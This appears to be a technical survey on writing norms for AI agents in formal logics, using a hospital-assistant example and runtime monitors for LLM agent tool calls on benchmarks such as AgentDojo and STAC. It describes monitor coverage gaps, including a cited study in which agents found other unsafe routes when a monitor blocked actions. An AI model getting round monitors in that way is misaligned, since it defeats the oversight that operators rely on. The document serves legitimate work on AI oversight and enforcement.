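# Choosing a formal logic for the norms and constraints placed on AI agents

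## What does it take to write a norm for an AI agent in a formal logic?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own sequence of actions, such as reading files, sending messages, booking appointments and calling other programs. The organisations that run agents give them rules, many of which exist only in English, in a policy document or in the instructions given to the agent's language model. The effect of those rules depends on how the model interprets them. A formal logic is a language with an exact grammar and exact definitions of when each sentence is true and what follows from it. Once someone has written a rule in such a language, a program can check whether it conflicts with another rule or whether an agent has broken it. Philosophers had begun to treat duties this way by 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright published one of the first serious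 systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission.

The choice of logic determines which norms one can state and which of those a computer can process. Many logics are available, and norms written in the more expressive ones usually take more computation to check.

### Norms and hard constraints

The central distinction, between hard and soft constraints, came up early in database design. A hard constraint in a personnel database might be that no employee holds a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at once. Any data that violate it are wrong. A soft constraint in a library database might be that borrowers return books within three weeks. Data that violate this rule may correctly show that a borrower is late. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, concludes that designers must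 not build the three-week rule into the system as a constraint, because part of the database's purpose is to record late books. A norm is a soft constraint addressed to an agent. It is either a duty or prohibition that the agent can break, or a permission that may lift one.

Treating a norm as a hard constraint produces a contradiction when the agent violates it. If a theory has the axiom that the agent sends no record to an outsider, and we add the fact from the agent's log that it sent record 17 to an insurer, the theory implies both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, including that the agent owes the patient an explanation, that it owes nobody anything, and that record 17 does not exist. The theory therefore becomes useless just when someone needs it to work out what the agent must do next.

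An obligation operator O avoids this, where O p means "it is obligatory that p". In standard deontic logic, the textbook system that grew out of von Wright's, O p is true when p holds in every ideal alternative to the actual world, and the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. So "O not-p" and "p" can both be true, and together they describe a violation without contradiction. In the library example, Meyer and colleagues mark a late book with a special violation proposition and use it as the condition of a further norm, that whoever fails to return the book must pay a two-dollar fine.

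Standard deontic logic can consistently describe the breach of a norm, but not a conflict between two norms. One of its axioms says that p and not-p cannot both be obligatory, so two contradictory duties make the theory inconsistent, which logicians count among the logic's paradoxes. Weaker systems drop that axiom. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic in which an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm is given a weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violations.

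The same distinction appears in the design of the agents themselves. Researchers on multi-agent systems call it regimentation when designers leave the agent no choice but to comply, and enforcement when the agent may disobey and face consequences. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) uses enforcement. Its agents compare compliant and non-compliant plans, and the norms each plan keeps or breaks count towards its utility. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), regimentation works only if someone can make violations impossible, and it cannot allow for exceptional cases, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency.

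The barrier is often easy to build for present-day agents. An agent with no tool for deleting files cannot delete any by calling one, and companies increasingly place a policy engine, a separate program outside the language model, between the agent and its tools. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) agree that this is the right place to enforce policy, but object that policy languages mostly return only "allow" or "deny". Such languages have no native way to attach a duty to an allowed act (install the software, then notify the security officer), to waive a duty in particular circumstances, or to state as a rule which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. A barrier is still worth having where nobody wants exceptions. However, it stops only the acts it recognises, so the hospital, bank or library still needs a sentence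 that classifies any forbidden act that gets through as a breach.

### What each family of logics adds

First-order logic has two quantifiers, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"), and both range over individual things: people, files, recipients, moments. The contract condition becomes

∀x ∀y ¬(Temporary(x, y) ∧ Permanent(x, y))

or, in words, no person x has both kinds of contract with any employer y.

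Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties, relations and functions. Its first step up is second-order logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) characterises by the phrase "for all properties", where first-order logic has only "for all elements". A short example is

∀X (X(a) ↔ X(b))

which is true when a and b share every property, and which can serve as a definition of a = b. The principle of mathematical induction has a similar form (whatever property holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of all numbers), and no first-order formula expresses it in full. The extra reach has a cost. Every valid first-order sentence has a proof in a standard proof system, as Kurt Gödel showed, and no proof system achieves the same for second-order logic on its standard reading.

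Intensional logic can leave the quantifiers as they are. Its addition is a stock of operators that apply to whole sentences:

O Returns(x, b)

for "x ought to return b", and in the same way "agent a knows that", "agent a believes that" or "agent a intends that".

A context is intensional if replacing a name with another name for the same thing, or a sentence with another of the same truth value, can change the truth value of the whole. Otherwise it is extensional. Negation is extensional because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) notes, if A and B have the same truth value, so do not-A and not-B. To see that obligation is intensional, suppose an agent filed a laboratory report and also misspelt the patient's name in it. Both claims are true, but a duty to file the report doesn't imply a duty to misspell the name. Swapping names after "knows" can also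 change the truth value, since a person can know that the morning star is the morning star without knowing that it is the evening star. First-order logic has no intensional contexts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, it is extensional by design because it was developed for mathematics. Higher-order logic is also extensional on its usual reading, which treats properties as sets. Moving to a higher order and adding intensional operators are therefore independent steps, and some logics do both.

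An intensional operator needs information about other possibilities as well as the actual truth value. Rudolf Carnap gave this idea the mathematical form that many later systems build on. The intension of an expression is a function that assigns to each possible state of the world whatever the expression picks out in that state, and its extension is the value of that function in one state. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension because they apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but they have different intensions because they could have applied to different ones.

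By this test, the temporal operators "always" and "at some earlier time" are intensional too, since whether the alarm is ringing now does not determine whether it rang earlier. They are the easiest of the intensional operators to handle, because one can quantify over moments as individual things, and an agent's log supplies the moments. Obligation is harder to handle because it is interpreted using worlds in which everybody does their duty, and a log does not supply those.

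"Intensional" with an s, which concerns substitution, is also easily confused with "intentional" with a t, which concerns mental states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional system" applies to anything whose behaviour people can understand by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, report that this was the predominant way to specify software agents at the time. An operator for "the agent intends that" is both intensional and intentional, whereas the obligation operator is intensional but doesn't describe anyone's state of mind.

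### Four jobs for a specification

The strengths a logic needs depend on how someone uses the formula. The four common uses need different inputs.

Checking for *consistency and entailment* requires only the rules and any background facts. Consistency asks whether some possible course of events satisfies all the rules, and entailment asks whether a further rule already follows from them. These are the same problem, since a rule follows from the others exactly when the others and its negation cannot all be satisfied. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot in the home of a person with mild impairments. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless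 the person refuses, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the refusal rule forbids any call until minute four. The paper suggests shortening the ban. Such conflicts can arise even when each rule is sensible and written without mistakes, so it helps to have a machine search for them.

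One of the tools they describe, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates a set of such rules into an extension of first-order logic, passes the result to a satisfiability checker, and turns the checker's proof of unsatisfiability into a diagnosis. Calinescu and colleagues use it to find contradictions, rules too weak to exclude behaviour the stakeholders want to prevent, and rules so strict that the robot cannot do its job. Reading norms as hard constraints does little harm here, because the agent has not acted yet and the question is whether it could obey them all.

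*Model checking* decides whether every run of a model of the system satisfies a formula. The model is usually a finite set of states with the possible steps between them. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes the standard method for temporal formulas, which translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs violating the formula, then searches for a run that the model and the automaton share. The result covers all runs of the model, including those nobody thought to test, but it holds only for the model, and the number of states tends to grow very rapidly as the system grows. Nobody has a manageable state diagram of a large language model (LLM), so for an agent built on one, engineers check the workflow or plan around the LLM instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38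 studies and counted 15 with methods that work before execution, most of which require a finite workflow defined in advance.

*Runtime monitoring* checks a single run of a system against a formula. It suits LLM agents well because it requires no knowledge of the system's internals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to recorded tool calls, using five reusable rules that share one pattern. In words, the rule for destructive acts is: always, for every action a, if a is destructive, then somebody approved a at some earlier time. The reference to the past matters because, as Kekatos et al. (2026) observe in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, a tool call on its own is almost always admissible, and the violation lies in how several steps combine.

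*Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that monitoring covers only some of the possible executions. A monitor also observes only the beginning of a run, so Leucker and Schallhart give it three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A duty to notify somebody "eventually" can never be judged false, since the notice might still arrive. If the duty has a deadline, the monitor can detect a breach. Blocking individual unsafe actions also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents handling customer transactions in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures come from one study and could easily change.

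*Theorem proving* needs axioms, a conjecture and a logic with a usable proof system. A proved conjecture holds in everything that satisfies the axioms, whether finite or infinite. Leucker and Schallhart wrote in 2008 that people applied theorem proving mostly by hand. That is now out of date, because AI systems find difficult mathematical results, which are then run through a proof checker such as Lean. In principle, this makes theorem proving more attractive for expressive logics, in which the other three jobs become difficult.

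### How hard is hard

Computer scientists grade such tasks by how the worst-case time or memory grows with the size n of the input. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it, and exponential if it behaves like 2 raised to such a power. Most of the tasks that arise when people put norms into logic fall into five grades.

| Grade | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| NP | A machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time; finding one may take far longer |
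| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, with no limit set on time |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough |
| Nonelementary | No tower of exponentials of any fixed height (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on, up to n) bounds the time |
| Undecidable | No algorithm halts on every input with the right answer |

A problem is "complete" for a grade of difficulty if it belongs to that grade and is as hard as anything else in it. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether the parts of a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that satisfiability is also NP-complete in the basic version of their deontic logic, without belief operators. Reasoning with its obligations is therefore no harder in this sense than reasoning in plain propositional logic, which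 is about as easy as reasoning with norms gets unless one gives up some of the propositional connectives.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that satisfiability needs exponential time, is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Older textbooks often make the broader claim that NP-complete problems probably need exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm, found by a Claude model and formalised in Lean, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. OpenAI's version, at least, has had no practical effect on solvers so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,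 which includes every input that fits in any computer.

Leucker and Schallhart point out that the core of model checking, deciding whether one nondeterministic automaton accepts everything that another accepts, is PSPACE-complete, whereas monitoring only requires deciding whether an automaton accepts one given run, which takes only logarithmic memory. EXPSPACE is worse, and better hardware does not solve the problem, because 2 to the power n is already about 10^30 memory cells when n = 100. The resources needed for a nonelementary problem eventually exceed any tower of twos of fixed height, and such towers grow from 2 to 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

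These are worst cases, and not every instance is as hard. Solvers can solve many large NP-complete problems quickly. Programs routinely prove first-order theorems even though validity in full first-order logic is undecidable, but they are not guaranteed to stop when the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

### A hospital assistant with six rules

Suppose that a hospital deploys an assistant agent with access to patient records, email and the appointment system, and gives it these rules:

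1. Never send a patient's record outside the care team.
2. If you do, notify the patient within a day.
3. A court order permits sending.
4. Never send a record to someone you believe to be an impostor.
5. No outsider may ever come to know that a patient was tested.
6. Obey every rule that the ethics board issues.

The rules are invented but ordinary. Joshi and colleagues' examples include a data-export ban that a legal subpoena overrides, a duty to notify that is triggered by an act, and a prohibition on health records that must cover a child's cancer file even if no one has listed that type of file by name.

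These norms require different things of a logic. The ban on sending concerns what the agent does, and a log of who received what is enough to check compliance. The duty to notify applies only once the agent has broken the ban, so it can never apply in a formalism that treats the ban as a hard constraint. The court order lifts a prohibition that was in force, so adding a rule can remove a conclusion, which is impossible in classical logic.

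The impostor rule depends on what the agent believes. If the agent takes a genuine doctor for a fraud and sends the record anyway, it has broken the rule. The rule about tests doesn't mention any act by the agent. Meyer and colleagues would call it an ought-to-be, a requirement on how things stand, whereas the ban on sending is an ought-to-do. An outsider might learn of the test from an appointment reminder, or from the agent's refusal to answer a question that it normally answers, so whether the rule is met depends on everything outsiders could infer from all they observe.

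The six English sentences do not settle whether an agent that sends a record under a court order must still notify the patient. The words "if you do" suggest that it must, while the idea that notice makes up for a wrong suggests that it need not. The sentences also do not determine which rule prevails if a court order permits a transmission from which an outsider learns about the test. An author who writes formulas has to decide such points. Using a language model to write the formulas does not remove the difficulty. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, between 24.8% and 34.2% of LLM translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A planning language is not a logic of norms, so the figure transfers only loosely, but it gives little reason to trust a formula just because it parses.

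The ethics-board rule is also awkward because it refers to rules as things that a board can issue, and the hospital adopts it before anyone knows what most of those rules will be.

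## What can first-order logic say about an agent's duties?

The hospital assistant's first three rules concern logged events in which the agent sends a record, the agent notifies a patient, or a court issues an order. First-order logic can describe these events, but it has no operator for "it is obligatory that", so an author has to express duties using predicates. The author can name breaches, treat each duty as an object, or track which events start and end a duty.

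### Breaches as facts

The simplest method adds one predicate, for violations. Let Send(a, x, r, t) mean that agent a sends record x to recipient r at time t. Let Team(r, x) mean that r belongs to the care team of the patient described in x, and Order(x, r, t) that a court order covers the disclosure of x to r at time t. Rules 1 and 3 then become a single formula:

∀a ∀x ∀r ∀t (Send(a, x, r, t) ∧ ¬Team(r, x) ∧ ¬Order(x, r, t) → Viol(rule1, a, x, r, t))

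If the agent has sent record 17 to an insurer without a court order, the formula implies that it violated rule 1, and the theory stays consistent. However, Viol is a predicate like any other, so nothing in the logic makes it bad. Its normative meaning comes from what the hospital does when Viol is true.

The arguments of Viol matter because knowing only that a violation occurred is not enough to trigger the right remedy. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) gives the example of a taxpayer who must pay within the first 31 days of the year. A violation in this example includes the year and the identifier of the tax rule.

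The exception for court orders relies on the assumption that if the log contains no order, none exists. This does not follow in classical logic, so programs often adopt the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not in the log as false. Registering an order then removes the conclusion that the agent violated rule 1, as rule 3 requires.

Adding another exception, such as one for emergencies, requires editing the formula. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues instead make exceptions part of the rule format in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). Their rehabilitation robot has default duties followed by "unless" clauses, and the last clause that applies takes priority. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them. If the exercises have caused physical problems,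 it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Deadlines are harder to handle. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines obligation and prohibition in terms of violations, each indexed by a norm and an agent. Its definition of obligation does not allow two obligations with different deadlines to hold at the same time, so it cannot represent a tenant who owes both May's rent and June's rent.

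### Duties as objects

Giving each duty a name of its own removes that difficulty. The technique is called reification, and *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it to the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on events. In place of tall(James), one introduces an object e, the state of James being tall, and writes tall′(e, James). Other predicates can then describe e. With time measured in hours, rule 2 becomes

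∀a ∀x ∀r ∀t (Viol(rule1, a, x, r, t) → ∃o (Duty(o) ∧ Bearer(o, a) ∧ Claimant(o, patient(x)) ∧ Content(o, notify(x)) ∧ Start(o, t) ∧ Deadline(o, t + 24)))

Under a second formula, the bearer breaches a duty by doing nothing that matches its content between the duty's start and deadline. Two leaks on different days produce two duties, each with its own deadline. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) works this way. Whenever a norm's condition comes true, the program creates new individuals in a knowledge base, each with a debtor and usually a creditor. The paper leaves open who the creditor is when someone runs a red light.

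In this formula, notify(x) is a term that names a type of act, not a sentence, so the formula doesn't represent what the act involves. This blocks unwanted inferences, such as deriving a duty to misspell a name in a report from a duty to file the report. It also blocks harmless ones, so a duty to notify the patient by letter doesn't imply a duty to notify the patient unless the author adds an axiom for that inference.

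The largest test of reification is DAPRECO, a knowledge base of more than 900 formulas that its creators say covers most of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić translated part of DAPRECO into a temporal logic in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) and found a number of inaccuracies in it, which they attributed partly to the choice of formalism. Their case study did not involve legal experts, but it suggests that people make mistakes when every norm is written as a set of predicates about invented objects.

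### Duties that begin and end

The event calculus answers a question that the previous formulas leave to the reader: which duties are in force right now? It describes change with four predicates. Happens(e, t) says that event e occurs at time t, Initiates(e, f, t) that e starts condition f, Terminates(e, f, t) that e ends it, and HoldsAt(f, t) that f is in force. One axiom connects them:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬∃e′ ∃t (Happens(e′, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(e′, f, t))

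In words, a condition holds if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. The condition can itself be a norm. *Knowledge Representation Concepts for Automated SLA Management*, which deals with contracts between service providers and customers, uses conditions of the form norm(S, O, A), for a subject, an object and an action. The hospital's rules need three clauses:

Initiates(send(a, x, r), owes(a, notify(x)), t) ← ¬Team(r, x) ∧ ¬HoldsAt(ordered(x, r), t)

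Terminates(notify(a, x), owes(a, notify(x)), t)

Initiates(issue-order(x, r), ordered(x, r), t)

Under these clauses, the agent does not have to notify a patient after a court-ordered disclosure. The English rules left this point open. A hospital that wants patients to be notified in this case can delete the last condition of the first clause.

Duties in the event calculus persist by default, which is usually right. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, get the same behaviour in a related formalism for reasoning about action. In their example, opening a door creates a duty to get it closed, and the duty lasts until something explicitly stops it. They express the duty with an obligation operator instead of reifying it, and they use an ordinary changeable condition to describe the possible worlds that interpret the operator. The boundary between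 first-order and intensional logic is therefore less sharp than it looks from the notation.

### Adding time bounds

Formulas with explicit time variables become hard to read once several deadlines interact. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) replaces the variables with operators, which one evaluates at each entry of a log. ONCE φ is true if φ holds at that entry or an earlier one. EVENTUALLY φ is true if φ holds at that entry or a later one, and ALWAYS φ if φ holds there and at every later entry. The word "metric" refers to the intervals one can attach: ONCE[0,24] looks back no more than 24 hours. Rule 2, with the exception for court orders, is then

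ALWAYS ∀a ∀x ∀r (send(a, x, r) ∧ ¬team(r, x) ∧ ¬ONCE order(x, r) → EVENTUALLY[0,24] notify(a, x))

Suppose the log has five entries, and neither the insurer nor the court belongs to a care team.

| Hour | Logged call | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send record 17 to an insurer | Stores record 17 with a notice due by hour 24 |
| 3 | Register an order to send record 31 to a court | Stores the pair (record 31, court) |
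| 5 | Send record 31 to the court | Finds the stored order, so no notice is due |
| 20 | Notify the patient about record 31 | Finds no match for record 17, which stays open |
| 30 | Notify the patient about record 17 | Reports a breach, because hour 24 has passed |

The variables matter for the entry at hour 20, because a rule that only checked whether the agent had sent a notice would have treated record 17 as settled. The breach occurred just after hour 24, but the monitor reports it at hour 30 because it gets the time from log entries. Regular clock entries in the log would shorten the delay.

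The monitor can report the breach of rule 1 at hour 0 because that rule refers only to the present and the past, so the log already contains everything relevant. The same applies to time limits that look backwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* includes a rule that an agent may export data only if it obtained consent in the previous 24 hours. If the agent obtains consent at hour 0 and exports data at hours 12 and 48, the monitor accepts the first export and flags the second immediately. If a rule uses a bounded future operator, the monitor has to wait until the interval closes.

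If a duty is written with an unbounded EVENTUALLY, failure to perform it can't be judged a violation until someone decides that the log is over. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, distinguish a formula that is false so far from one that no continuation can make true. While a request is unanswered, the formula is false so far, and the verdict becomes final when the session ends. This suits a duty that belongs to one session, but the hospital's notice may fall due long after the session that made it necessary, so a deadline is safer there.

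According to *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025), the monitoring tool DejaVu handles only past operators, while MonPoly, another monitoring tool, handles both past and future ones. MonPoly sometimes rejects a formula as not monitorable, and it can be hard to work out why.

Preventing a breach requires control over the agent's actions as well as a log of them. Hublet and colleagues classify events by whether the enforcing program can suppress them and whether it can cause them. Rule 1 is enforceable if the email tool always requests the program's permission before sending. Blocking alone cannot enforce rule 2, which the agent breaches by not sending a notice, so the program must be able to send the notice itself.

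It also matters whether the log records attempts or completed actions. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a monitor that reads attempts goes permanently into violation after one forbidden request, even if a barrier blocked it. If the barrier then refuses every request while the monitor is in violation, the agent can do nothing more. Ferrando instead proposes checking whether the current request is permitted, given the actions that took effect. The hospital needs the same distinction for rule 2, or patients will receive notices about leaks that never happened.

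### Undecidable to reason with, routine to check

The undecidability of first-order logic concerns entailment, which depends on every structure in which the rules are true, including infinite ones. A monitor checks a formula against only one structure, the log, which is finite. A simple program can evaluate a formula with k variables over n logged values by trying all n^k combinations, though real monitors store tables of partial matches instead. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) describes several temporal logics for which entailment is undecidable but working monitors exist.

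A program can't check a rule against every member of an infinite domain. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) works with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, many of whose clauses begin "for all senders, recipients and messages". There are infinitely many possible messages, but a hospital has sent only finitely many. The paper therefore requires each quantifier to carry a condition, such as "p₁ sent m to p₂", whose instances a program can list. Under this requirement, a rule can cover "every exported file without consent" but not "every file without consent".

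A monitor can run for years on a contradictory rulebook, reporting a breach whatever the agent does. Finding the contradiction beforehand requires checking what the rules entail, and that check is guaranteed to give an answer only if the formulas are restricted.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies MFOTL to agent runs that other researchers recorded for two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. Its five general rules, which require approval before a risky kind of action, flagged 70.1% of 1,931 harmful runs in AgentDojo and 71.8% of 483 in STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, far too many for a program that blocks actions. A programming error probably doesn't explain the STAC result, since MonPoly, its formally verified version and DejaVu all flagged the same 347 runs.

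The false alarms come from the data, so we can learn little about the logic from the headline figures. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contains an approval, so "approved at some earlier time" is always false and each rule reduces to a list of risky actions, which a keyword filter would catch equally well. In τ-bench, where agents talk with a user throughout the task, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. None of the benchmarks has timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test the time limits.

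Ferrando states the underlying requirement exactly. Let obs(τ) be what a monitor sees of history τ, and b(τ) the correct verdict. An exact monitor exists if and only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for all histories τ and τ′ that can occur. A log that omits approvals fails this condition for any rule about approval. So does one that records approvals without saying which task they were for.

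A better test of the logic is a rule whose history the logs do contain. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule flags any payment without approval. A more specific rule flags payments to anyone the agent has not previously seen as a party to a transaction:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE known_payee(p)

The change cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but it also cut detection from 79.2% to 70.0% of harmful ones. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from several models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. This is good evidence that quantifying over past events helps, although 24% is still a high false-alarm rate. The rule also depends on who can write to the log. The researchers later tightened it to trust only payees that appeared in the answer to one of the agent's lookups, and both rates stayed the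 same.

Other systems from 2026 keep the temporal part propositional and handle data separately. *MENTOR* (2026) uses linear temporal logic for the order of tool calls and a constraint solver for their arguments. A language model labels plain-English tool outputs, so each verdict again depends partly on a model. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores whole runs and can distinguish an answer based on retrieved documents from the same answer given without retrieval. Xiao and colleagues compile their formulas into automata. On four benchmarks, their system was competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails, and far faster per call. They also point out that policies in another system, FORGE, have no temporal operators and can require an earlier event but not a follow-up. Rule 2 requires a follow-up, so it could not be written in FORGE.

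MFOTL also could not express some policies. About 29% of the STAC cases are harmful because of what a text means, and the rules can detect them only through the act of sending the text. On R-Judge, a benchmark where such cases dominate, the general rules were barely useful, flagging 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

Another gap concerns chains of unknown length. Suppose the hospital forbids putting a record anywhere that a chain of forwarding links could carry it outside. Kekatos et al. argue that first-order temporal formulas cannot in general express this rule, because one formula can follow only a fixed number of links. They add a monitor for reachability and another for text. In their simulations, only all three together stopped every violation.

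Some rules that require counting can be expressed in MonPoly, which has a counting operator. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses this operator to forbid operating a device three times within six hours. By contrast, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that propositional past-time logic has no numerical aggregation and so cannot naturally state a rate over a rolling window.

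### eFLINT, a norm language in use

eFLINT is a programming language for norms whose design draws on logic programming and whose behaviour has a formal description in the event calculus. Its programs declare facts, acts and duties. A duty has a holder who must fulfil it and a claimant to whom it is owed, so rule 2 could begin

```
Fact day-passed Identified by record
Duty notice-duty Holder agent Claimant patient
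  Related to record
  Violated when day-passed(record)
```

An act can create or end duties. An agent that performs a prohibited act causes a violation, but the act still has its effects, which is the right way to model a norm.

Whether a later file can add an exception depends on how the author writes the original rule. If a derivation rule makes sending permissible when the recipient belongs to the care team, a later file can add a second derivation rule for court orders, because eFLINT treats derivation rules as alternatives. If the author instead makes the recipient's membership of the team a precondition, later files can only make the rule stricter, because all preconditions must hold.

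van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, list eleven systems that use eFLINT, most of them prototypes. The exception is a Dutch government-backed platform for exchanging data, released in October 2025, which enforces its own governance rules and parts of the GDPR. Its specification had 1,543 lines in April 2026. The most complex sample scenario, with 49 statements, took 3.7 seconds to evaluate, against 19.5 seconds with the older interpreter. That is acceptable for a data-sharing transaction but slow for an agent that makes many tool calls a minute.

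eFLINT has several acknowledged limits. It has no clocks, so another program has to supply day-passed at the right moment. It equates a prohibition with the absence of permission, so it cannot represent an explicit permission that conflicts with a prohibition. It also cannot rank norms. If one policy permits a disclosure and another forbids it, the prohibition wins by default. The older interpreter could also choose unpredictably between mutually exclusive conclusions. A newer one, built on a solver called Clingo, exposes such cases by returning several answers or none. Neither interpreter can explain how a fact came to be true, which is a serious gap when a patient asks why the hospital disclosed a record. Model checking an eFLINT program requires finite domains, and the latest version of the language has no formal semantics.

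### Rules about rules and states of mind

Reification can handle some norms about norms. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) gives the example of a secretary who must note in the diary that a manager is obliged to attend a meeting. Reification treats the manager's obligation as an object, so the secretary's obligation can refer to it. The hospital's rule about the ethics board is harder to handle. A first-order formula can express that breaching any rule the board has issued is a violation. But the quantifier ranges over the names of rules, not their contents, so somebody must still write what counts as a breach of each new rule.

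Beliefs can appear as predicates too, but no program can look up their truth values. HIPAA allows a hospital to give information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious. Garg and colleagues represent this belief with an undefined predicate, and a person has to supply its truth value. Their logic can express all 84 of the law's clauses about transmitting information. They estimate that a program can settle every basic condition in only 17 of these clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. When some conditions remain unsettled, their algorithm returns a shorter formula that contains only those conditions.

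This may be enough for the hospital's rule about impostors if the agent logs the result of an identity check before it sends anything. The rule about tests is different because no log entry records that an outsider has learned something, and a knowledge predicate that applies to names of sentences leads to contradictions under plausible axioms. What the outsider can infer also depends on which other courses of events would have looked the same to them, and the log contains only the events that happened.

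## Can duties be reduced to statements about what happens over time?

The monitors for the hospital assistant need only a description of the event sequences in which the agent breaks a rule, and they have no symbol for duty. If such descriptions captured everything about a duty, deontic logic would be unnecessary, and engineers could treat norms like any other software requirement.

The usual language for these descriptions is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It resembles the metric logic of the monitors but has no clock times and no variables for records or recipients. Letters stand for whole statements, and four operators place them in time:

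| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next moment |
| G p | p always holds, from now on |
| F p | p holds now or eventually |
| p U q | q holds now or eventually, and p holds at every moment until then |

A formula is true or false of a run, which here is an infinite sequence of states. For example, ¬read U destroyed is true of a run if the data are eventually destroyed and nobody reads them before then.

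By a theorem that goes back to Hans Kamp's work in 1968, LTL can express exactly those properties of runs that first-order formulas can express when their variables range over moments and their only relation between moments is order. The formula G(p → F q), for instance, has the same meaning as

∀t (p(t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ∧ q(u)))

LTL is therefore a compact notation for part of first-order logic. If LTL cannot express something about a duty, writing out the moments explicitly does not help.

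LTL's main attraction is that mature model checkers exist for it. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking into a method that the hardware and software industries use widely. Checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, but according to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018), one method runs in time exponential only in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the model. The method therefore suits short rules and models with millions of states. Engineers also use LTL with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. From a formula and a simplified model of the environment, a program can build a "shield" that blocks actions likely to lead to a breach.

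### Maintenance and achievement

A maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold at every moment while the obligation is in force, whereas an achievement obligation requires a condition to hold at least once during that period. The hospital's ban on sending records outside the care team is a maintenance obligation, because the agent must not send them at any point while the ban applies. The duty to notify the patient is an achievement obligation.

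*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives a formula for the breach of each kind of obligation. Let b be the event that triggers the obligation, p its content and d its deadline.

- Breach of a maintenance obligation: F(b ∧ (¬d U ¬p))
- Breach of an achievement obligation: F(b ∧ (¬p U d))

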